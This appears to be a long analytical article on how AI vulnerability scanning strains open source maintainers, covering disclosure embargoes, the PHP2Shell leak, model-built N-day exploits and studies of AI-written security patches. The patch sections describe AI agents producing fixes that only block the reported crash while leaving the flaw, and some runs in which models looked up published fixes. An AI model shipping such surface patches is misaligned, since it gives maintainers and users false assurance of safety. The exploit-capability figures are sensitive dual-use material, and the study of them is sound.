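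Anthropic's May update gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still inside the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

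The 90 days still explain part of the gap in November. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted ledger entries for the security company VulnCheck around the start of September, when about 2,500 findings had reached maintainers. Roughly half of November's reports were therefore at most about two months old. But even if all 629 fixes were for the older half, about three quarters of that half would still be unfixed.

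Garrity's fix rate of 0.8% looks far worse than the 12% that Lbath and colleagues use, mostly because they divide by different totals. The 12% comes from the 629 fixes in the two Anthropic rows of the earlier table. Garrity found 202 findings marked as fixed and divided by all 26,153 candidates, most of which Anthropic had not yet sent to anyone. His 202 fixes are about 9% of the roughly 2,300 candidates that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn.

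The fix counts also differ between the dashboard and the ledger. At the time of Garrity's count, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, counting any flaw for which the maintainer had released a fix, whether or not the maintainer had replied to the report. The ledger had received only two bulk updates since May, so many of its entries were probably out of date. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, had found a similar gap in June, with 27 fixed findings in the ledger and 88 published notices on the dashboard. He suspected that AI was helping to maintain the ledger and that nobody was reviewing it closely enough. The dashboard's number of fixes divided by the number of reports is the better measure of how maintainers cope, since a maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported.

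Garrity's count also shows how much sorting was left for maintainers. The ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones, and maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

### What a maintainer can do

**Ending bounties.** Now that searching for flaws takes little effort, a bounty rewards people for sending in as many AI-written reports as they can. curl stopped receiving slop after it ended its bounty, but models were improving quickly in the same months, so that may not have been the main reason. Ending the bounty did not reduce the number of reports. LeadDev reports that Stenberg rejected the alternative of charging reporters a deposit because it conflicts with the openness of open source.

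A project can refuse any report that lacks a working demonstration. For *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), researchers submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. Each report included a minimal input that triggered the bug and the exact commands to run it. The submitters reran every test on the latest version, colleagues checked that the test used the program correctly, and a named person answered the maintainers' questions. Maintainers gave a definite verdict on 39 reports and accepted 37 of them (95%). The study had no comparison group and covered bugs rather than vulnerabilities specifically, so it gives little evidence of how many vulnerabilities such a rule would let through. Lbath and colleagues know of two bounty programmes that demand proof, and neither has measured the effect.

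Maintainers need proof they can run, because a transcript of a crash can be faked convincingly, as it was in the invented curl report. Even proof that runs can't settle whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code, which most of curl's good reports now get wrong.

Curl's pause in accepting security reports gave seven people a rest, and several other projects copied it. No emergency followed. Organisations that issue CVE records must respond within 72 hours to some critical flaws, but Stenberg had told the CVE programme that someone else could issue a record if necessary, and nobody needed to.

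The disadvantage of a pause is that it may only delay reports. At one report every 20 hours, about 40 would build up in 33 days. In the example above, where the average report takes a little over four and a half hours, handling them would take 184 hours. A team with ten spare hours a week would need more than four months to catch up. Attackers also keep searching during the pause. Stenberg said he would be surprised if the break had given them an advantage, but admitted that nobody knew yet. Other security teams he belongs to took no break and saw no slowdown in July, so one project's pause does little for anyone else. A milder option is GitHub's temporary limit on what certain users can do in a project, which GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* lists among its tools for maintainers.

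**Selling support.** Customers with a paid contract could still report flaws to curl in July. Stenberg thought this might persuade worried companies to sign up, but none did, and he concluded that commercial users were not worried. Contracts pay for some curl developers to work full time, and they give a maintainer a defensible reason to answer paying customers first. Donations pay for little expert time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, thanks two new sponsors for $1,000 a month each. Each sponsorship would buy ten hours a month from an expert charging $100 an hour, about a quarter of one week's load in the example.

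Maintainers who scan their own code can choose when to do it, don't need to agree on an embargo with an outsider, and know what the code is for. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for this approach as moderate, because three vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own products. They note that the number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain. Anthropic reported in May that companies using its Claude Security tool on their own code had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open source maintainers had patched a total of 97 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them.

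But those companies have staff to sort reports. curl runs four AI tools on its own code (Codex Security, ZeroPath, Augment Code and GitHub Copilot) and still received more than one outside report a day in June. Different tools find different flaws, and maintainers have to sort each tool's output too.

HackerOne released tools early in 2026 that use AI to sort reports. Models are well suited to removing duplicates and rerunning tests, but they don't yet seem reliable at judging severity, given the gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers'. Of the five findings from the first Mythos Preview scan of curl, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Letting a model close reports on its own would save the most time, but it could also close an important report.

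**Joining a scanning service.** The record of OSS-Fuzz suggests that maintainers act on reports they have asked for, but requested reports can still be poor. The scanner that curl tried produced 45 reports, and the team accepted only five as vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, three were not bugs, and one proposed a patch that would have created the flaw it warned about. The maintainers worked hard for days to reach a first verdict on all 45. Some maintainers ask Anthropic for its unchecked findings, but the fix rate for findings sent directly to maintainers is 5%. A service that delivered a few findings a week, worst first, would suit a volunteer better than one large batch.

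### A pilot with fewer reports

In autumn 2026 GitHub and its parent company Microsoft ran a pilot, Codename MDASH, in which their own staff sorted findings before maintainers received any. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. The maintainers received a report only after these steps. The trial covered AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

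By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. The share fixed was more than twice that for bulk reports, some of which maintainers had had for much longer. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a report normally takes half an hour to an hour, and that a confirmed finding with a suggested fix saves much of that time. A Netty maintainer said that the hard part was now fixing the flaws, which depends entirely on how much time the maintainers have.

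The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. If one person checked each project, that was about an hour per report. If all seven worked full days on it, that was nearly seven hours per report, about as long as Robinson's busiest maintainers spend. So the pilot may have moved most of the work to people with salaries without reducing it. All six projects also receive money from a GitHub fund, and Microsoft announced the results together with a new version of its model. The pilot is still the most encouraging result on sorting so far, but nobody has shown that it would work for 680 projects.

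### Whether reports still deserve special treatment

Maintainers are free to ignore an ordinary bug report. Valsorda used to teach new members of the Go security team that vulnerability reports were different. The finder was doing the project a favour by keeping quiet, so the team owed them a quick answer and public credit. He argues that in 2026 neither the finder's insight nor their silence is worth much, because anyone, including an attacker, can get the same insight from a model. In his view, judgment about which findings are real is still scarce, and maintainers can't get it from an outsider they don't already trust. He says a security inbox has about the same proportion of useful findings as a model's raw output.

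He reached this view reluctantly. Days before writing the post, he had told colleagues that curl's break went too far, because dropping a security report felt wrong. By the time he wrote it, he could no longer think of an argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

William Woodruff, who sorts well over a dozen reports a week, agreed. Many of those reports describe real defects whose effect on a typical user is unclear. He has also found that he can ban badly behaved reporters, since someone else will soon send a better report of the same flaw.

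Frederik Braun objected that some reports are still special, and that projects should make these easier to recognise. A project can publish its threat model, which states the attacks it tries to prevent, and ask for evidence that a flaw falls within it. Valsorda accepted this, and suggested that security teams may next have to learn to sort special reports from the rest quickly. curl's October release supports Braun's view. The team rearranged its schedule for one of the release's 22 flaws, and the other 21 could have waited for the planned date.

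Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wanted maintainers to rely more on researchers they know. This could save them time. If reading a report takes four hours and 15% of strangers' reports are real, maintainers spend about 27 hours reading for each real flaw. With a researcher who is right 60% of the time, they spend under seven. Valsorda agreed that investing in Forsén would have been worthwhile, but doubted that investing in researchers would be worthwhile often enough, just as training new contributors often isn't because many of them leave. Favouring familiar names would also put most newcomers at the back of the queue, and newcomers now earn most of the credits in CVE records.

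An advantage of Braun's approach is that a stranger can meet the standard. But it works only if reporters can judge severity, which both people and models often get wrong. curl has relied on reporters' judgment since 26 October, when it began asking people to file low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues and report only serious ones privately.

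## Deciding when to make a flaw public

curl's new rule gives up secrecy for minor flaws and keeps it for serious ones. Secrecy gives a maintainer time to repair a flaw while few people know about it. If the finder published at once, every attacker would learn of the flaw while no user could install a fix. Under an embargo, users are in danger only from attackers who find the flaw themselves or hear about it from someone who shares the secret.

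Secrecy also has drawbacks. Users who haven't heard of a flaw can't switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, and a maintainer without a deadline can put off the repair. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw was disclosed. An embargo doesn't stop attackers who already know about the flaw, so Google's Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw instead of 90 when it sees attacks under way.

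### How often two people find the same flaw

The estimate of 5.7% a year comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had gathered over 14 years, and checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, covers more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and estimates that someone else independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

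The two studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed any by spy agencies or criminals who kept quiet. The flaws they studied were also good enough to build an attack on, which probably made them harder to find. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates in software that many people were being paid to search.

If other people find a flaw at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one of them does so during an embargo is:

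chance of a collision = 1 − e^(−T/m)

The chance that someone else finds a flaw during an embargo of length T is 1 − e^(−T/m), where m is the average time until someone else finds it. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, m is 17 years and the chance during a 90-day embargo is 1.4%. If m is six weeks, the chance is 88%.

| Average time until someone else finds the flaw | 7-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
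|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years (RAND, 5.7% a year) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 4.5 years (Herr and colleagues, 20% a year) | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 1 year | 1.9% | 7.9% | 22% |
| 6 weeks | 15% | 51% | 88% |

The steady rate understates the chance that someone else finds the flaw in the first few weeks. Herr and colleagues found that 20% of Android flaws were found again within 90 days, nearly four times the 5.4% in the table. Second finders tend to come soon after the first because both are searching the same new code or trying the same new tool. AI probably makes this more common, since thousands of people get a new model on the same day.

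The next person to find a flaw may not be an attacker. Nobody knows what share of finders would use a flaw to attack, but suppose it is one in twenty. If someone finds the flaw every six weeks, an attacker finds it every 120 weeks on average, and the chance of an attacker finding it within 90 days is about 10%. At that rate, an embargo would still be better for users than publishing without a fix. But a project with fifty such flaws under embargo should expect attackers to find about five of them before the 90 days are up.

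Attackers sometimes find a flaw before the researcher who reports it. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a control panel that web hosting companies give their customers, disclosed a serious flaw. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) dates the first attacks to 23 February and the researcher's private report to mid-April. Attackers most likely found the flaw independently, weeks or months before the researcher did. The embargo on the report therefore kept secret a flaw that attackers already knew about.

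### What a public fix gives away

Attackers can also learn of a flaw from its fix, which open source developers usually add to the public code before releasing the fixed version.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of how well its models could use such fixes. The test used 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model saw the public code change, but not Mozilla's notice or the original finder's demonstration, and had three tries per flaw. The researchers checked whether it could trigger the flaw, then whether it could build a working exploit. They repeated the test on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

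| Model | Firefox: flaws triggered | Firefox: exploits built | Windows: flaws triggered | Windows: exploits built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, while Mozilla's users waited a median of 19 days after a fix became public for the release that contained it. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model charges, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. That is a problem for administrators who use those ratings to decide which updates can wait.

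The Firefox exploits worked only against the JavaScript engine running on its own. In the full browser, an attacker would also have to get past Firefox's other defences. Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on the public models, and they note that an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They also gave each model the fix and its severity rating. An attacker watching Firefox's public code before a release would first have to pick the security fixes out of a great many ordinary changes, and Mozilla doesn't normally publish the ratings until the release. The study shows that an attacker can build exploits within the 19 days, but it did not test the work of finding the right change.

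Restricting Mythos Preview gained little time, because GLM 5.3 soon came close to matching it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

Some fixes stay visible for much longer than 19 days because nobody copies them into the version people use. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searches public projects for security fixes that are on the main branch, where developers work on the next version, but missing from the latest release. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says his search has produced thousands of results, including serious flaws in popular projects.

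The maintainers usually knew that they were fixing a vulnerability. Many of their change descriptions cite the number of a security notice, which is how Nisimi found his most serious examples. He blames the way small projects work. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, so someone has to copy each fix by hand, or set up automation and remember to use it. Nisimi works for a company and did the count himself, and maintainers may dispute some of the cases. Still, maintainers can remove this kind of leak without finding new flaws, by checking the latest release against fixes that are already public.

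### PHP2Shell

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger take over a server without logging in. The flaws affected every version since 2012.

The first signs appeared in 2024, when the security company Quarkslab audited PHP. Mihail Kirov, who worked on the audit, writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he reported two problems in the same part of the code, one of which was recorded as only a crash. A PHP developer fixing one of Quarkslab's findings then noticed the deeper problem. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), every possible fix would have slowed PHP down, broken existing programs or required changes to many outside extensions. The security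 team needed a consensus to decide and couldn't reach one. Nobody knew how to use the flaw in an attack, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The security company Wiz reported more ways to attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported others on 18 September. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, the chance of anyone else finding the flaw within two weeks of the first report would have been 0.2%.

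Calif and OpenAI were less independent than they look. Calif worked with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), so the two probably searched with closely related tools. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often people using different methods find the same flaw. It is more useful for predicting what happens when many people use similar models, as is now normal.

The secret held for about ten weeks, while developers changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. They gave the fix in advance to companies that distribute PHP, and planned to publish on 22 October. It leaked in three steps, which Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes from the Foundation's account:

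1. On the afternoon of 20 October, the CVE numbers of the flaws began to circulate online.
2. Calif published a video of its working attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people to build exploits.
3. Early on 21 October Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, released packages containing the fix.

The Foundation released the fix a day earlier than planned, and says it couldn't have released it sooner because distributors were still packaging it. The Foundation accuses Chainguard of letting any attacker study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, answered that reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up.

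Later evidence gives Lorenc some support. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one of them. Either someone had found the flaw independently or the secret had already got out. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the earliest suspicious request reached its honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers try, about 16 hours before the release and therefore after the leak. The honeypots couldn't be taken over, so they can't show whether the attempts would have worked.

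Even if attacks had begun, Chainguard's release protected only its own customers. Once attackers know about a flaw, an embargo does little good, and the best response is to release the fix to everyone at once. PHP couldn't do that because the packages weren't ready. A project with a dangerous flaw under embargo should therefore prepare an emergency release early, even one with a rougher fix, in case the flaw leaks.

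Corvin (2026) reported a week later in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries and taken over 24 firewalls. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of large-scale attacks, and Whittaker (2026) thinks a wave of mass hacks was largely averted, as he writes in *PHP had a rough week for security*. The embargo failed in its last days, but by then the developers had had most of the ten weeks they needed for an unusually difficult repair. If Calif had published on 11 August, most of the world's websites would have spent those weeks with a public flaw and no fix.

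In *PHP2Shell*, Katie Moussouris (2026), who runs Luta Security, compares the case to a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. Makers of DNS software prepared fixes in secret and released them together in July. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference in August, but other researchers worked them out and the details leaked within two weeks. Moussouris calls PHP2Shell the same story with "AI sprinkles on top", and expects many more multi-party disclosures because people using AI are auditing the same basic software.

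She is right about the leaks. Someone can post a video by mistake, or a supplier can disclose before the others, without any help from AI, and the risk grows with the number of people who share a secret. If each of 30 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 26%, and with 100 organisations it is 63%. But AI increases the number of finders, and each one adds another organisation to coordinate with.

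### The policies now in use

Projects have responded to collisions and leaks in different ways:

| Who | What becomes public, and when |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, since July 2025 | The vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of the report. Technical details after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix that met the deadline |
| Linux kernel | Bugs found with AI count as public from the start |
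| curl, since 26 October 2026 | Low- and medium-severity flaws at once. Serious flaws stay private until the release |

Project Zero used to announce nothing about a flaw until it published the details. It added the early notice because a fix often reaches the original project long before it reaches the products that include the project's code, and the makers of those products need to know that a fix is coming. The notice leaves out anything that would help an attacker locate the flaw, but leaving this out was a stronger defence in 2025 than it is now. In Xint's test in September 2026, finding a flaw that the testers knew was there cost $4, and anyone who reads an early notice learns which product has a flaw worth looking for.

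The Linux kernel's rule follows from the duplicate reports that Tarreau described. If two people report the same bug on the same day, others have probably found it too, and a private discussion only delays the repair. But this reasoning depends on the finder's tool. A flaw found by a cheap scan in an afternoon is likely to have many finders, while one found by a costly search with an unreleased model may have only one. Publishing the second kind before a fix exists tells attackers about a flaw they would probably not have found themselves. The rule also depends on finders admitting that they used AI.

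curl's rule sorts flaws by severity instead. It loses less secrecy than it seems to, because anyone with a good model could probably have identified the repairs for minor flaws that the team already added to the public code before each release. Under the new rule, the curl team also avoids the work of a private report for flaws that matter little. The risk is a misjudged flaw. If a reporter files a serious flaw as a minor one, everyone can read about it before the team has started on a fix.

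Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wants projects to release faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument that embargoes protect less than they did because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Valsorda's claim that a finder's silence is no longer worth much also supports faster releases. The table of collision chances supports them on timing. If someone else finds a flaw every six weeks, cutting the embargo from 90 days to seven lowers the chance of a collision from 88% to 15%.

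A shorter embargo helps only if the project can finish the fix in time. With a seven-day limit, the attack on the PHP flaw would have been public for about nine weeks before a fix was ready. That limit would suit a one-line mistake in a project with automated tests and someone available to publish a release. Deadlines based on how hard the fix is would serve users better than a single deadline for every flaw, although they would give vendors an incentive to overstate the difficulty.

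Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

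The Act doesn't affect ordinary embargoes, because companies don't have to report a flaw that nobody is attacking. A company that makes firewalls like the 24 that attackers took over, and sells them in Europe, would have a day to warn the authorities after learning of a break-in. While the law was still a draft, security experts objected in an open letter that it would give government agencies a list of unrepaired flaws, which spies might use or thieves might steal. The final text allows the national team that receives a report to delay passing it on for security reasons. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the company has already sent the report to someone else. Most of the Act doesn't apply to volunteers who publish code without selling it, and the foundations that support them have lighter duties than manufacturers.

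### Flaws that no quick fix can cure

All these policies are written for flaws that can be repaired in weeks or months. Flaws in cryptography take much longer to fix. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but withheld the algorithms and their methods.

When an algorithm has a weakness, every program, chip and bank card that uses it has to switch to another one, and both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm before either can drop the old one. If the switch takes two years and someone else finds the weakness after one year on average, the chance that it stays secret until the end is only 14%. Secrecy can therefore cover the first part of the switch at best, and owners of the most important systems have to use that time to move first.

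The companies announced that weaknesses exist, which gave owners a reason to start. Many would otherwise probably have put off a change that costs money and brings no visible benefit.

Rival laboratories and hostile governments also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, and they will search harder for it. Owners don't know which systems to replace first. If the companies named the algorithms that are still safe, a bank could plan better, but an attacker would also have fewer places to search.

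A company with ten thousand devices in the field can't yet tell which of them use a weakened algorithm. Its safest course is to list everywhere it uses cryptography and start with the data that must stay secret longest, since an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once it's known how to break the algorithm.

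## Writing and checking the fix

Most flaws are much easier to repair than a weak cryptographic algorithm, but a repair can still go wrong in three ways. It can block one attack and leave the underlying mistake in place. It can break something that used to work. Or it can be missing from older versions that the project still supports and many people still run, which is the kind of missing backport that Nisimi searches for.

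### Stopping a crash without removing the flaw

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a lightweight version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions that a virtual machine carries out. The compiler passes up to 14 values to a call one by one, but packs 15 or more into a list. One kind of assignment adds two values of its own, so the compiler should have started packing at 13, but it started at 14. With exactly 13, the virtual machine counted 15 values, looked for a list, and treated an ordinary value as the location of one.

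mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value really was a list. The reported crash stopped, but the virtual machine reads values in several other places, and a similar assignment to an array still read memory it should not. If the first of the 13 values happened to be a list, the check let it through and the program carried on with the wrong data.

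A fix can also reject valid input. PHP's range function, which lists the values between two limits, crashed when one limit was the number 9.9 and the other an empty array. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two repairs. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides how to treat mixed inputs. The alternative raises an error, just before the point where PHP crashed, if either limit is not text. Both stop the crash and pass all of PHP's older tests, but the alternative also rejects 9.9 paired with the text "0", which PHP should accept. It fails only a test that the developers added with their own fix.

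### How often fixes fail

People also write incomplete fixes. Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open source projects. Lbath and colleagues report that about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability fully. The Linux kernel has stricter rules for security fixes than for other changes, yet *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) analyses 2,626 incomplete security fixes.

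Three studies from 2026 measured AI-written fixes against stricter standards than a single test. Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests the original developers had added with their fixes. An AI patch had to stop the crash and pass both the project's older tests and the developers' new ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the developers' tests about 61% of the time. The 61% figure may be slightly too low, because some of the failures may be sound repairs that differ from what the developers had in mind.

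Shen and colleagues built a harder test of 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent could not fix them by patching only the place where the program failed. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it, because models memorize published fixes. On an older benchmark, a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the ones the developers had written years earlier.

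To check a patch, the researchers ran fuzzers for 20 minutes to produce two sets of inputs. One set triggered the same flaw in other ways, and the patched program had to handle all of them without crashing. The other set was harmless, and the patched program had to give the same output as a version with a correct fix. The patched program also had to pass the project's own tests. The best of 11 agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but met all the conditions in only 59.2%. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

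Of the best agent's 81 near misses, 41 were local checks like the one in mruby. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted the agent's score only to 61.5%. Systems built for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did worse than general-purpose agents using the same model, partly because they followed fixed steps designed around the weaknesses of older models. For repair, the choice of model seems to matter more than how the work is organised, whereas Provos called finding flaws a problem of organisation.

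The lowest figure comes from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) by 1Password, a company that sells password managers. 1Password tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws, including ones in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each correct fix required changes in several places. The researchers ran each model on each flaw 540 times, varying the instructions and how freely the model could work, then excluded 400 runs in which the model had looked for the published fix. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% were complete and harmless, and 20.1% removed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

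| Study | What it tested | Stopped the known attack or crash | Met the full standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, best of 11 agents | 213 flaws, chosen to be hard to locate | 97% | 59% |
| Le and colleagues, newest model | 112 past bugs | About 90% | About 61% |
| 1Password, two models | 6 recent flaws with complex fixes | 86%, in a recount by Trail of Bits | 26% |

A test that only replays the known attack would give all three groups good marks.

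### The dispute over 1Password's figure

Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises the objections Trail of Bits raised in September. Some of 1Password's instructions told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and the researchers left the models' reasoning settings at their defaults. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches that blocked the supplied attack, but says this figure greatly overstates how many were complete repairs.

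Wrong advice explains only part of the low score. With wrong advice, 15% of the patches were good. With carefully checked advice, 31% were, only five points above the average. The difficulty of the six flaws probably matters more. 1Password deliberately picked complex ones, which news reports often left out. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), one of the researchers explains that they also wanted flaws less than two months old, so that the models could not have learned the fixes in training.

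The grading is another weak point. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), the paper behind the company's post, reports that the two models graded their own and each other's patches. The researchers averaged the grades, and people looked only at disagreements. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, finds arithmetic errors in the paper and rejects its claim that there was little earlier research.

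flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* is a polemic, but it makes a fair point: the paper compares the 26% with nothing. For two programs the paper does show what people did. The Linux kernel's maintainers and those of freenginx, a web server, each released a first fix that was itself defective. Two cases can't establish a rate, and Li and Paxson's 7% isn't a fair comparison either, since it describes fixes that projects had already accepted, while 1Password graded raw drafts.

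Both sides have an interest in the result. 1Password's research advertises its new security team, and its paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland are the better guide to current models because they tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and CyberScoop noted that 1Password did not. In the Maryland test, that model still failed on two flaws in five.

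### Fixes that people check first

Programmes in which people check the drafts report much better results. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects between April and October 2025. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for Patch the Planet and paired them with maintainers. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week.

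These numbers are compatible with the poor scores. If an agent gets a quarter of its drafts right and experts throw away the rest, maintainers see only good patches. Neither programme's headline figures include the hours experts spend on the failed drafts. The count of 72 fixes is evidence that AI can help to repair real software, including very large programs, but it doesn't show how many drafts people rejected.

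### When drafts stop helping

Suppose a small team has 40 hours a week for security fixes, and each fix takes eight hours, as in the earlier curl example. Checking the report, writing the public notice and preparing the release take three hours, and writing and testing the repair by hand takes five. The team finishes five fixes a week.

Now an AI system drafts every repair. Someone spends r hours reviewing each draft, a share p of the drafts is good enough to use, and the team writes the remaining repairs by hand after all:

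hours per fix = 3 + r + (1 − p) × 5

fixes per week = 40 / hours per fix

| Time to review a draft | 90% of drafts usable | 60% usable | 26% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| 1 hour | 8.9 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| 2.5 hours | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 hours | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The 60% column is close to the best agent's score in PatchBench, and the 26% column is 1Password's average. The 90% column is a guess for simple flaws, where a few neighbouring lines need changing. Wheeler thinks AI can be especially good at fixing these.

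Drafts stop helping when the review takes as long as the work they save:

r = p × 5 hours

If 90% of the drafts are usable, the team saves time as long as each review takes less than four and a half hours. The limit falls to three hours at 60% and to an hour and 18 minutes at 26%. The limit is the same if the team asks for another draft instead of writing the repair by hand, because it then reviews an average of 1/p drafts per fix, where p is the usable share. Even perfect drafts that needed no review would raise output only to 13 fixes a week, because each fix would still take three hours of other work.

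The price of drafting patches barely matters compared with the $100 an hour that an expert's time costs. 1Password paid $2.11 to $2.81 per attempt, so at a 26% success rate, a usable patch costs about $8 to $11 in model charges.

Much therefore depends on how long a proper review takes. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. In that case r is about five hours, and drafts help only if nearly all of them are right. Their argument seems right for the mruby flaw, where a reviewer has to trace the crash back to the compiler, but wrong for a missing length check, which anyone who knows the code can confirm in minutes.

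There is hardly any direct evidence on time saved. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which eight doctoral students repaired flaws in short Python programs. They took 13.8 minutes on average with a chatbot and 15.6 minutes without one. The group was too small for the result to be conclusive, and the chatbot, GPT-4o mini, was far weaker than current models.

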